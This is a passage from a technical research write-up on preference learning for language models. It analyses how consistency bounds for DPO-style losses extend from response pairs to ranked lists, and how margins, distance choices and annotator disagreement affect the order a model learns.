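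| Qwen3-8B, false winner | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With clean labels, the larger model reversed 31.9% of test pairs after Plackett–Luce training and 34.2% after DPO. The smaller model did slightly better with DPO. Since DPO was trained on only one pair from each list, these differences combine the effects of the loss and the extra data. The robust loss helps most when every list has a false winner, but only at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.1 it does worse than the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss, so the benefit depends on tuning ρ.

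A second experiment tested the effects of list length and robustness separately. The models generated their own responses during training, and a reward model ranked them. When Qwen3-8B was trained without the robust term, GPT-4 preferred its answer to the dataset's chosen one on 25.0% of prompts with two responses per list and 23.8% with four. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), these shares were 27.7% and 28.9%. The robust term therefore helped more than the longer list did, and it helped even at K = 2, where each list is a single pair.

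Longer training may also explain part of the 13-point gain from longer lists. Zhao and colleagues' Mistral model took 3.6 times as long to train on all pairs from eight responses as on one pair from each prompt. A single-pair run with 3.6 times as many prompts would test this explanation.

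## Carrying the margin argument from a pair to a list

Mohri and Zhong's margin-shifted bound relies on the fact that a misranked pair always has a loss of at least Φ(−γ). The Plackett–Luce loss has a similar property on lists of any length, so the bound extends to permutation error with the same coefficient. The extended bound holds for every distribution and every class of score functions, but its additive gap grows with the length of the list and soon exceeds 1 for a model with a limited score range.

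### A wrong order needs a wrong stage

Each stage of the Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's next choice among the responses not yet placed. Number the responses from observed best to worst. If the model's order differs from the judge's, then some response j that the judge placed below response k scores at least as high as k. Response j is still unplaced at stage k, so the probability of the right choice there is at most

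$$\frac{e^{h_k}}{e^{h_k}+e^{h_j}} \;\le\; \frac12 .$$

That stage has a loss of at least log 2, and no stage has a negative loss. Therefore

$$L_{\text{perm}} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{PL}}}{\log 2}.$$

The limit that an average loss of 0.1 sets for pairs, 14.4%, also holds for permutation error on a list of twenty.

In 2009, Chen, Liu and colleagues proved a stronger form of the inequality for web search in *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank*. They treat ranking as a sequence of classification tasks, one per stage, and show that the number of wrong stages is at most the loss divided by log 2. In their example, the right order is A, B, C and the model scores the three items 2, 3 and 1. The first stage is wrong because B scores above A. The second stage is right because, with A removed, B scores above C. The loss is 1.534, so the bound is 2.21 wrong stages, while the actual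 number is one.

Chen and colleagues also derive an upper bound on 1 − NDCG. For four responses with gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the bound is 0.909 times the Plackett–Luce loss. The worst order has a 1 − NDCG of 0.386, so the bound is informative only when the Plackett–Luce loss is below 0.425. Weighting each stage of the loss by its gain and discount tightens the bound. On the OHSUMED search benchmark, the weighted loss raised NDCG over the top five places from 0.447 to 0.459.

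Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) had already linked this loss to permutation error when they introduced ListMLE in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. Their guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data, under conditions on how rankings are distributed, and they left the rate of convergence to future work. The log 2 inequality needs no such conditions and holds at every value of the loss.

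### The list bound

To add a margin, shift every comparison within every stage by γ:

$$L_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j>k} e^{\,\gamma-(h_k-h_j)}\Big).$$

The loss at stage k now stays high until response k leads every later one by more than γ, and it is still convex in the scores. If a later response scores at least as high as response k, its term in the inner sum is at least e^γ, so the stage loss is at least log(1 + e^γ). The shifted loss divided by log(1 + e^γ) is therefore never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the order is wrong.

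The rest of the pairwise proof carries over, with averages now taken over prompts and whole lists. With R, R* and M now referring to permutation error, the result is

$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \frac{R_\gamma(h) - R_\gamma^*(H) + M_\gamma(H)}{\log(1+e^\gamma)} + A_\gamma(H),$$

$$A_\gamma(H) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[C_\gamma^*(H)\big]}{\log(1+e^\gamma)} - \mathbb{E}\big[C^*(H)\big].$$

At K = 2, the list has one stage with one comparison. The loss becomes log(1 + e^(γ−u)), where u is the winner's lead, and the inequality is Mohri and Zhong's Theorem 6.2 for the logistic loss. The coefficient is the same at every list length, so the length affects only the size of the loss and the gap.

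Disagreement among judges widens the gap more for lists than for pairs. Under the Plackett–Luce model with scores log 4, log 2 and 0, even the true scores have an average loss of 1.553, or 2.24 after division by log 2. Subtracting the unavoidable permutation error of 0.619 leaves a gap of 1.62, so the bound excludes nothing. When judges agree, the gap depends on how far apart the model can place its scores.

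### Near-identical responses

Theorem 4.3, the negative result for pairs, also has a list version. It assumes that for every ε > 0, some prompt has K different responses whose scores are all within ε of one another under every function in H. It also assumes that H can put these responses in any order and contains the zero function.

With m responses left to place, every function in H has a loss of at least log m − ε at that stage. Summed over the whole list, the loss is therefore at least log K! − (K − 1)ε, while the zero function's loss is exactly log K!. For K = 4 and ε = 0.01, the zero function's loss is 3.178, and every function in H has a loss of at least 3.148.

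Sorting tied scores requires a fixed tie-breaking rule. If every judge gives a different order from the one this rule produces, the zero function has a permutation error of 1, and some other function in H has an error of 0. The minimizability gaps are again zero. Any valid Γ must then be at least 1 at (K − 1)ε for every ε, so by continuity it is at least 1 everywhere. If the judges give the exact reverse of the tie-breaking order, the zero function reverses every pair, so the same conclusion holds for the share of reversed pairs.

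Mohri and Zhong's definition of equicontinuity does not support this proof, because it guarantees only two near-identical responses. Suppose A and B are nearly identical, C is quite different, and every judge ranks them A, B, C. The zero function's loss is log 6, or about 1.792. A function that scores A and B alike and scores C far lower has a loss of about 0.693. The zero function's surrogate regret is therefore about 1.1. A bound that allows a large error at that regret could still be useful at smaller regrets.

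The earlier negative theorem of Mao and colleagues assumes equicontinuity in the more usual sense, at a point in the interior of the input space. Each function in the class then gives nearly the same score to all inputs close enough to that point, so there are as many near-identical items as the proof needs. Text has no interior points in this sense, so a theorem about responses has to assume the K near-identical responses directly.

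The argument for permutation error is different and needs only one near-identical pair. Swapping A and B in the observed order A, B, C changes the Plackett–Luce loss of any function in H by less than ε, because the swap affects only one stage's sum and the two scores are almost equal. A function within ε of the lowest loss for A, B, C is therefore within 3ε of the lowest loss for B, A, C. The function cannot produce both orders, so for at least one of these labels its permutation error is 1 and its surrogate regret is at most 3ε. This again means that Γ must be at least 1.

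The same argument gives a weaker result for pairwise disagreement because it guarantees only one reversed pair, which is a sixth of the pairs in a list of four. Showing that a bound on pairwise disagreement is completely uninformative requires a list in which all the responses are close.

Both proofs use the unlikely case of unanimous judges. Wu and colleagues name near-ties as one source of unreliable rankings, and judges who see four almost identical answers will rarely agree on an order.

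As with pairs, the margin-shifted bound stays valid on such lists only if the gap is large. With no margin and K near-identical responses, the gap is close to log(K!)/log 2, which is 1 for a pair, 4.6 for four responses and 44 for sixteen.

### The score range a list uses up

When consecutive responses in a ranked list of K differ in score by at least γ, the highest and lowest scores differ by at least (K − 1)γ. If the model's scores can span a range of at most B, the margin γ can therefore be at most B/(K − 1).

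This weakens the hard-margin bound. For DPO, the bound's coefficient is 1/(βγ), so for a pair drawn from the list it is at least (K − 1)/(βB). With β = 1 and B = 6, that minimum is about 0.17 for K = 2, 0.5 for K = 4 and 2.5 for K = 16. A range of 6 is reasonable to try because SA-DPO reached an average score difference of 6.32 in Mohri and Zhong's synonym test.

The hard-margin condition is stricter than this calculation suggests, because it applies to every pair of responses to a prompt, even pairs that never appear in the same list. With a range of 6 and a margin of 2, a prompt could have at most four possible responses. A list version should require the margin only between responses that judges rank in the same list.

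With the shifted loss, a limited range enlarges the gap instead. Suppose judges agree and the model ranks every response correctly, with its scores spaced equally over the range B. Its permutation error is then zero. The table shows the upper bound on this error, obtained by dividing the shifted loss by log(1 + e^γ).

| List length and range | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, B = 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
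| K = 4, B = 3 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 2.31 |
| K = 4, B = 12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| K = 16, B = 12 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

A range of 3 is more than enough for a pair but too small to give a useful limit on the error for a list of four. A range of 12 is enough for four responses, but for sixteen it gives a limit of about 12, and the error can't exceed 1. Adding a margin loosens the limit in every row because it increases the loss by a larger factor than it increases the divisor.

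Unequal spacing helps very little. For K = 4 and B = 3, the best spacing lowers the limit from 1.68 to about 1.66. More generally, let d_k be the lead of response k over the next one. The loss at stage k is at least log(1 + e^(γ−d_k)), and the leads add up to at most B. Since this function is convex and decreasing, the total is smallest when all the leads equal B/(K − 1). With unanimous judges, then,

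$$A_\gamma(H) \;\ge\; (K-1)\,\frac{\log\big(1+e^{\,\gamma-B/(K-1)}\big)}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}.$$

When K = 2, the right side is the margin-capacity profile ρ of the logistic loss. For sixteen responses with a range of 12 and no margin, the right side is 8.0, so the bound is uninformative however the scores are arranged.

The next table turns the question round and gives the range that a perfectly ranked, equally spaced list needs when there is no margin.

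| List length | Range needed for a limit below 1 | Range needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 16.4 | 32.3 |
| 16 | 46.4 | 80.7 |

The required range grows roughly as K log K. A longer list has more leads to fit in, and each lead must be larger because the stage losses add up. For DPO with β = 0.1, a range of 11.3 in scores corresponds to 113 in log-ratios. Long responses might reach that, since log-ratios accumulate over hundreds of tokens, but a short fine-tuning run may well not reach it.

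Part of the problem is the target. Permutation error counts one exchange of neighbours as a total failure, and the limit must cover the chance of a mistake anywhere in the list. Counting reversed pairs gives better results from the same scores. If m later responses score at least as high as response k, stage k accounts for at most m reversed pairs and has a loss of at least log(1 + m). The ratio m/log(1 + m) increases with m, and m is at most K − 1, so

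$$L_{\text{pair}} \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{\log K}\,L_{\text{PL}}.$$

For sixteen responses with a range of 12, this limits the share of reversed pairs to 39%. The logistic loss summed over pairs gives an even tighter limit. Divided by log 2, it is an upper bound on the number of reversed pairs, which limits the share to 12%. For four responses with a range of 3, the two limits are 42% and 30%.

These limits give bounds of the same form as before, each with its own approximation gap. The sum over pairs also works with any non-increasing Φ and any margin, because the pairwise inequality applies to each term separately. For long lists and a modest score range, it is more realistic to aim for a guarantee on reversed pairs.

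### Margins that depend on distance

SA-DPO gives similar responses a smaller margin. Its natural list version replaces γ by a margin for each comparison:

$$L_{\tau d} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j>k} e^{\,\tau d(y_k,y_j)-(h_k-h_j)}\Big).$$

At K = 2, this is the SA-DPO loss. Distances are never negative, so a wrong stage still has a loss of at least log 2, and the list bound holds with coefficient 1.44. If all responses in a list are at least d_min apart, the coefficient falls to 1/log(1 + e^(τd_min)).

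A list has K(K − 1)/2 distances and therefore as many margins to meet. If d obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going direct, a model that meets the K − 1 margins between neighbours meets all the others too. For the first three responses,

$$h_1-h_3 \;\ge\; \tau d(y_1,y_2)+\tau d(y_2,y_3) \;\ge\; \tau d(y_1,y_3),$$

and longer stretches work the same way. The required score range is then τ times the length of the path that visits the responses in ranked order.

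That length depends on both the ranking and the responses. Suppose four responses form two pairs of close paraphrases, with a distance D between the pairs and almost none within them. If judges rank both members of one pair above both members of the other, the required range is about τD. If the two pairs alternate down the ranking, the required range is about 3τD, and the model must also separate paraphrases that have a different response ranked between them.

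Mohri and Zhong define the structure-aware margin with a "distance metric", which by definition obeys the triangle inequality. Their main experiments use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings), but Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that this is not a metric. For example, if three responses have embeddings at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance between neighbours is 0.293, so the two steps add up to 0.586, but the distance from first to last is 1. With τ = 3.4, a model that exactly meets both neighbouring margins separates the outer responses by 1.99, while the loss requires 3.4.

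Longer lists make the mismatch worse. If sixteen responses are spread evenly over the same 90 degrees, the fifteen neighbouring distances add up to only 0.08. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows that any function of the angle that starts at zero and is increasing and strictly convex near zero breaks the triangle inequality. Cosine distance is such a function, since it grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so the inequality also fails among near-synonyms.

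The bounds still hold, because neither Mohri and Zhong's proof nor the list version uses the triangle inequality, and the loss above includes the outer pairs explicitly. But developers who use cosine distance will require too little separation between outer pairs if they impose margins only between neighbours, and will underestimate the score range they need if they add up neighbouring margins.

Using the angle itself as the distance, d(y, y′) = arccos(cos θ) = θ, fixes this. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) includes a short proof that angular distance obeys the triangle inequality. In the example, the two steps of 45 degrees add up to 90. For responses spread along an arc and ranked in that order, the margins between neighbours add up to the margin between the first and last responses, so the required range does not grow with K. Schubert gives an alternative,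 √(2 − 2 cos θ), the straight-line distance between the embeddings after scaling them to length 1.

The repair partly undoes what SA-DPO is for. With cosine distance, a pair of responses with a similarity of 0.95 gets 5% of the margin of a pair at right angles. It gets 20% with angular distance and 22% with the straight-line version. Suppose developers reset τ so that a pair at the average cosine distance in Mohri and Zhong's training data, about 0.21, keeps its margin of 0.7. The pair with similarity 0.95 then has a margin of 0.34 under angular distance, compared with 0.17 under cosine distance. The 2012 result rules out a smoother compromise based on the angle, because a margin that shrinks like the square of a small angle cannot obey the triangle inequality.

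The other choices of d that Mohri and Zhong suggest need the same check. Their edit distance for code is normalised, and normalising can violate the triangle inequality. The count of insertions, deletions and substitutions satisfies the inequality, but the count divided by the length of the longer string may not. For example, "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart, a normalised distance of 1, but each is one edit from "aba", a normalised distance of 1/3.

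The difference between reward-model scores satisfies the triangle inequality. If judges rank the responses in the reward model's order, the margins between neighbours add up exactly to the margin between best and worst. The required range is therefore τ times the spread of the rewards, regardless of the list's length. But for a fixed spread, the average margin between neighbours shrinks in proportion to 1/(K − 1) as the number of responses, K, grows. A model that only just meets these margins will have a high loss at many stages, and the bound on its permutation error will be as loose as before.

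## Why one score per response fails when annotators disagree

Mohri and Zhong introduced margins to deal with scores that are too close together, but margins do not remove the separate problem of disagreement among annotators. A list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and annotators can split differently on each one. A model that gives each response one score has only K − 1 independent score differences to reproduce all of those splits.

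### Three comparisons, two free differences

When each response has one score, the score differences between A and B and between B and C determine the difference between A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a fraction η of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, its score must exceed the second's by log(η/(1 − η)) to match that split. The differences required for A over B and B over C may not sum to the one required for A over C, in which case no set of scores can match all three splits.

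One score per response can't reproduce the preferences of five annotators when three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The difference between two scores should equal the log odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Sixty per cent prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C, so A should lead each by log 1.5, or 0.41. B and C should then have equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C, which requires an infinite difference. The conflict remains if opinion on B and C is a little less uniform. If 95% prefer B, B should lead C by 2.94, so A would have to lead C by 3.35. That lead corresponds to a 97% preference for A over C, but the true figure is 60%.

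In a list of K responses, the score differences for (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 of the pairwise comparisons are determined by the other differences. This number grows with the length of the list, from 3 for four responses to 21 for eight.

Mohri and Zhong remark that giving each response a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. The five annotators' majority preferences contain no cycle, since most annotators prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. Scores could therefore rank the responses A, B, C and agree with every majority, but training with the usual losses produces a different order.

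### What each loss learns from the five annotators

Minimizing the all-pairs logistic loss makes each response's predicted win rates against the others add up to its Borda count, the average number of responses that annotators rank below it. The model therefore ranks responses by Borda count, which is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. With C's score set to 0, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55, so B ranks first.

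Plackett–Luce training starts from the same five rankings but uses a different loss. If v_A, v_B and v_C are the softmax weights of the three responses, the average loss is

$$-0.6\Big[\log v_A+\log\frac{v_B}{v_B+v_C}\Big]-0.4\Big[\log v_B+\log\frac{v_C}{v_A+v_C}\Big].$$

The loss is lowest at weights of about 0.324 for A, 0.530 for B and 0.146 for C, so the order is again B, A, C. The fitted model gives this order a probability of 37%, although no annotator chose it. It gives a probability of 25% to the order A, B, C, which 60% of annotators chose.

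| Share preferring | Annotators | Fitted by all-pairs loss | Fitted by Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| A to C | 60% | 78% | 69% |
| B to C | 100% | 82% | 78% |

With the all-pairs loss, the fitted shares add up to the correct total for each response but are wrong for every comparison. A's shares add up to 1.2, but they understate its support against B and overstate it against C.

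The all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses can produce different rankings. For three responses, the Plackett–Luce loss depends on the data only through how often each response comes first and how often it comes last, and it gives last places more weight than the Borda count does. Suppose 68% of annotators rank A, B, C and 32% rank B, C, A. A has the higher Borda count, 1.36 against 1.32 for B, and the all-pairs loss puts A first. Plackett–Luce training instead returns B, A, C, an order that no annotator gave, even though most of them chose A, B, C.

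Softmax training on the winner alone learns the order A, B, C. The softmax probabilities move towards 60% for A and 40% for B, and C's score falls without limit because C never wins. This order also has the lowest permutation error here, but winner-only training doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three annotators in ten rank A, B, C, three rank A, C, B and four rank B, C, A. Winner-only training again learns A, B, C, which is wrong for 70% of annotators, while B, C, A would be wrong for only 60%.

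The common practice of training on only each annotator's best and worst responses can bring the loss close to zero even when the model's ranking matches no annotator's. If some annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, the training pairs are "A over C" and "B over A". These pairs don't conflict, so a model can push its loss towards zero by scoring B far above A and A far above C. This gives the order B, A, C, which differs from both groups' rankings.

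| Training | Learned order | Permutation regret | Regret in reversed pairs | NDCG regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all pairs | B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Plackett–Luce | B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logistic, best against worst | B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Softmax on the winner | A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |

The last column uses gains of 2, 1 and 0.

### A counterexample that no margin repairs

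The Plackett–Luce row shows that no H-consistency bound for this loss and permutation error can hold for every distribution if H contains both the loss minimiser and a function that ranks the responses in the order A, B, C. With a single prompt, both minimizability gaps are zero. The minimiser has zero surrogate regret but a permutation regret of 0.6, so the bound would require Γ(0) ≥ 0.6, whereas the definition sets Γ(0) = 0. With the 68% majority, the minimiser's permutation regret is 0.68.

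When annotators disagree, one score per response can fail even if the responses are arbitrarily different and the class contains every possible score function. The negative theorem for near-identical responses, by contrast, required a class of score functions that could not separate some responses.

In the minimiser, B leads A by 0.49 and A leads C by 0.80. A hard margin below 0.49 therefore leaves it in the class, and the counterexample is unchanged. A larger hard margin excludes this score function but doesn't help either. Writing a, b and c for the scores, the average loss is

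$$\log(e^a+e^b+e^c)-0.6a-b-0.4c+0.6\log(e^b+e^c)+0.4\log(e^a+e^c).$$

If a is above b, exchanging the two scores lowers this loss by

$$0.4(a-b)-0.2\big[\log(e^a+e^c)-\log(e^b+e^c)\big]\;\ge\;0.2(a-b),$$

because the bracket is at most a − b. The exchange leaves the distances between the scores as they were, so it respects any margin. Similar exchanges show that A must score above C. Whatever the margin, then, the learned order is B, A, C and the permutation regret is 0.6. Mohri and Zhong's hard-margin theorem, which has no additive gap, has no counterpart for this loss and target.

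Shifting the loss by γ fails in the same way. With γ = 1, the shifted list loss is lowest at scores of 0.91 for A, 1.72 for B and 0 for C, and B stays above A for every larger shift. The margin-shifted list bound holds on these data only because of its additive term, the margin approximation gap, which is 1.83 with no margin and 1.67 with γ = 1. Permutation error cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out any possible value of the error.

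Further training can also make the order worse. Any scores that put A first have a Plackett–Luce loss at least 0.03 above the minimum. If training stops early, the model might still have the order most annotators gave, but it would lose that order as its loss approached the minimum.

Mohri and Zhong suggest that structure-aware margins might limit the harm from disagreement by giving controversial pairs smaller margins. With the logistic loss over all pairs, this would not help the five annotators. Let γ be the margin on the pairs A–C and B–C, γ′ the margin on A–B, and u the lead of A and B over C when the two are tied. Raising A's score and lowering B's by the same small amount then changes the loss at the rate

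$$0.4\,\big[\sigma(\gamma-u)+\sigma(\gamma+u)-\sigma(\gamma')\big].$$

The first two terms add up to at least 1 and the third is below 1, so the rate is always positive. B comes first for any non-negative margin γ′ on the controversial pair.

### The same misfit inside the pairwise bound

The pairwise theory treats each pair as a separate input, so this kind of disagreement appears in the minimizability gap. If a model could fit the three pairs separately, its logistic losses would be 0.673, 0.673 and 0, an average of 0.449. The best single set of scores has an average loss of 0.560, so the surrogate gap is the difference, 0.111.

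The order A, B, C is best on all three pairs, so the target gap is zero. After perfect training, the square-root bound limits the pairwise regret to at most √(2 × 0.111), or 0.471. The worst of the six orders has a regret of 0.467, so the bound is correct but excludes none of them. The actual regret of B, A, C is 0.067, one-third of the 0.2 regret on the pair it gets wrong.

The gap vanishes for the class of all measurable functions when each function takes the prompt and both responses together and its output can be set independently for each comparison. This rule does not extend to functions that score one response at a time. The scores in this example are unrestricted and the gap is still 0.111, so a larger network would not reduce it.

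### Measuring the misfit with triangle-curl

By the calibration inequality of Wills and colleagues, a model with excess loss t loses at most √(2t) in pairwise accuracy. But a model that scores each response separately may be unable to bring t to zero. In October 2026, they published a way to separate this remaining loss from the loss caused by the network's limits, and they ask how large it must be.

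Their measure starts from the preference log-odds f*(x, y, y′) = log(η/(1 − η)). For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt x, the curl is the sum of the log-odds round the triangle:

$$\operatorname{curl}(A,B,C)=f^*(x,A,B)+f^*(x,B,C)+f^*(x,C,A).$$

Score differences cancel around a triangle, so preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model have zero curl. Conversely, if every triangle has zero curl, f*(x, y, y₀) can serve as the score of y for any fixed reference response y₀. The triangle-curl I(f*) is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently.

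Let S be a class of score functions and s*(x, y) the average log-odds of y against a randomly drawn response. The lowest excess logistic loss within S then satisfies

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,I(f^*)\;\le\;\inf_{s\in S}\big(L(\Delta_s)-L^*\big)\;\le\;\frac18\inf_{s\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,I(f^*),$$

where Δ_s is the score difference under s. The upper bound follows from two facts. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so its excess is at most one-eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. And that squared error splits into the distance from s to s*, which a better network can reduce, plus a remainder of I(f*)/3, which it cannot. The lower bound needs an extra condition, that all true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ, because the curvature then can't fall below δ².

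The theory doesn't cover the original five-annotator data, because Wills and colleagues assume that the log-odds are finite and square-integrable, which excludes pairs on which everyone agrees. If 95% of annotators prefer B to C instead, the curl is 2.94, since the two terms involving A cancel. Three independent draws from the three responses are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl, which averages the squared curl over such draws, is 1.93. The bounds then place the lowest excess loss between 0.0008 and 0.080. The true value is 0.046 when averaged, as in the bounds, over independently drawn pairs, a third of which pair a response with itself. In general, the curl terms in the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(4δ²), which is 100 here because δ is 0.05.

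The upper bound becomes looser as agreement grows. If 99.9% of annotators prefer B to C, the bound is 0.44, but the true excess is about 0.07. Such strong agreement will be common because ranked lists often contain one response that is plainly worse than another.

For ReLU networks, Wills and colleagues prove that the first term of the upper bound shrinks to zero as the network grows, while the curl term remains. They also give a finite-sample version. If the model clips its scores to between −3 and 3 and trains on 60,000 independent pairs, the sampling term that doesn't depend on the network's complexity is 0.067 at 95% confidence. That term alone allows a loss of 0.36 in pairwise accuracy. The theorem also assumes that pairs are independent, but the six pairs from one ranked list of four responses are not.

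Triangle-curl measures how badly scores fit the preference probabilities, not how badly they order the responses. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C, the curl is 0.85, but the all-pairs loss still learns the right order. Zero curl doesn't guarantee a good order for lists either. If half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair is evenly split and equal scores fit perfectly. But nearly equal scores can produce the order B, A, C, which has a permutation regret of 0.5.

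Estimating the curl also requires more data than most preference datasets contain. A single ranking is always internally consistent, so data with one annotator per prompt provides no direct evidence of inconsistent log-odds. Wills and colleagues leave developing an estimator to future work.

### How the choice of pairs changes the answer

Preferences also depend on which comparisons enter the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study triples of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. They prove that Bradley–Terry holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is the logarithm of its probability under the preferred distribution divided by its probability under the rejected one. Conversely, any preferences that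 follow Bradley–Terry could have come from independent draws of this kind. They warn that writing the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence, so Bradley–Terry may not fit the resulting data.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the closest ones that do, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs and weighted by how often the data compare each pair. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two synthetic datasets with the same closest scores, one that follows Bradley–Terry and one that doesn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1 on both. The average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. More data can't remove all of the second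 dataset's error, because even the closest Bradley–Terry preferences differ from the true ones.

The order can depend on how often each pair appears in the data. For the five annotators, B comes first when all pairs are equally common, but A comes first when the pair A and B is more than twice as common as each of the other pairs. Training only on each annotator's best and worst responses is an extreme case. The pair B and C never appears, and the pair A and B appears only when B wins, so the recorded preference for B over A is 100% although 60% of annotators prefer A.

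### Richer features do not resolve the conflict

A reward model computes its score from a vector of features, the embedding, so responses with the same features must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from averaging preferences over responses with the same features. The agreement cost is the remaining misfit between those averaged preferences and the scores. They argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more conflicts, so a medium-sized embedding may be best.

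The paper's own example suggests instead that richer features don't increase the total loss. In it, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. If the features separate all three, the embedding loss is zero and the best scores are all equal, with an agreement loss of 0.057 per pair. If the features merge two of the responses, these two values swap and the total is the same. More generally, if a richer embedding keeps all the information in a coarser one, a flexible score head can reproduce every score function that the coarser one allowed, so the lowest attainable loss never rises.

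Dong and colleagues report that the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, both in synthetic data and in data on jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot dialogues. In the synthetic runs, each larger embedding contains the smaller ones by design, so any increase in the total at higher dimensions must come from how they fitted the scores.

Their lower bounds on the agreement cost are also limited. The main one counts only majority cycles, so it is zero for the five annotators. A sharper version uses the same sum of log-odds as triangle-curl, but it applies only to rewards that predict a preference no more lopsided than the true one on every pair. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild. With 95% preferring B to C, the condition limits the difference between the scores of A and C to 0.41, but the scores that minimise the loss put A 1.13 above C. The bound therefore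 doesn't apply to the scores that training would find.

### The case for the Borda order

One could argue that B, A, C is a good order and that permutation error is the wrong measure, since every annotator ranks B first or second while two in five rank A last. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how well the Borda order serves users on average. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing that fitted Bradley–Terry rewards sort responses by Borda count, and they show that in their setting DPO is equivalent to training with a reward model.

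In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(λ(u(y) − u(y′))), where λ describes how sharply choices follow utility. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case. With unlimited data and no requirement to stay close to a reference model, the distortion of the Borda winner is at most D², where

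$$D=\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. For λ = 1, D is 1.08 and D² is 1.17, so Borda is close to the best possible. At this level of noise, the chance of winning a comparison is almost proportional to the difference in utility, so average wins are a good indicator of average utility. For λ = 5, D is 2.5 and D² is 6.4. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda is strictly worse than the optimum D whenever there are at least three responses.

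The result is worse when the trained policy must stay close to a reference model, as in DPO, because the distortion can then grow exponentially with λ. In the construction Gölz and colleagues use to show this, one response dominates the comparisons but the reference model almost never produces it. The rewards of two other responses depend mainly on how each compares with the dominant one, and a tiny minority with strong preferences reverses their order. The policy can realistically produce only those two responses, and it favours the one with far lower average utility. The construction requires comparisons drawn from a very different distribution than the reference model's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions match.

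The Borda order of two responses also depends on which other responses are in the list. If the five annotators compare only A and B, A wins by three to two and gets the higher score. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, puts B ahead. Adding a fourth response that everyone ranks just below C would widen B's lead in Borda count from 0.2 to 0.6. In preference training, the procedure that samples the responses can therefore influence which of two good answers the model learns to prefer.

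Another option is to let the model write k responses and the user pick one, as in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026). Cai and Zheng prove that, with suitable training, at least k/(k + 1) of the time the user prefers their pick to a single response from any rival model. That is two-thirds for k = 2, and no method can guarantee more than k/(k + 1) in general. For the five annotators, offering A and B together would give everyone their first choice. But the policy must keep both responses likely, and a consistency bound for one ranking doesn't cover that.

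The target loss depends on which of these views of disagreement developers take. Those who accept the Borda order can use NDCG with equal-step gains or Spearman's rank correlation. For complete rankings, minimizing the all-pairs logistic loss then gives the right order, and the regret bound for unrestricted scores holds however annotators disagree. That bound does not apply to Plackett–Luce training, which can produce a different order from Borda, as it does with the 68% majority. Developers who want the order that most annotators gave have to model more than one score per response or assume that annotators disagree only in certain ways.

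## Using bounds from classification and structured prediction

Classification theory has H-consistency bounds for problems with many labels. These bounds can apply to a ranked list if the label is the winning response, the whole order, or the preferred response in each pair. Each choice gives a valid theorem, but the last two need more scores per list than a reward model or DPO supplies.

### Picking the winner

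As noted earlier, top-1 error treats a list as a classification problem with K labels, one for each possible winner, and softmax cross-entropy on the winner suits it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first H-consistency bound for it. With R as the top-1 error and t as the surrogate regret plus its minimizability gap, the bound is

$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{2t}.$$

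The limit does not depend on the number of labels, so it is the same for forty responses as for a pair. Mao and colleagues also prove that no bound for this loss can improve on the square-root rate.

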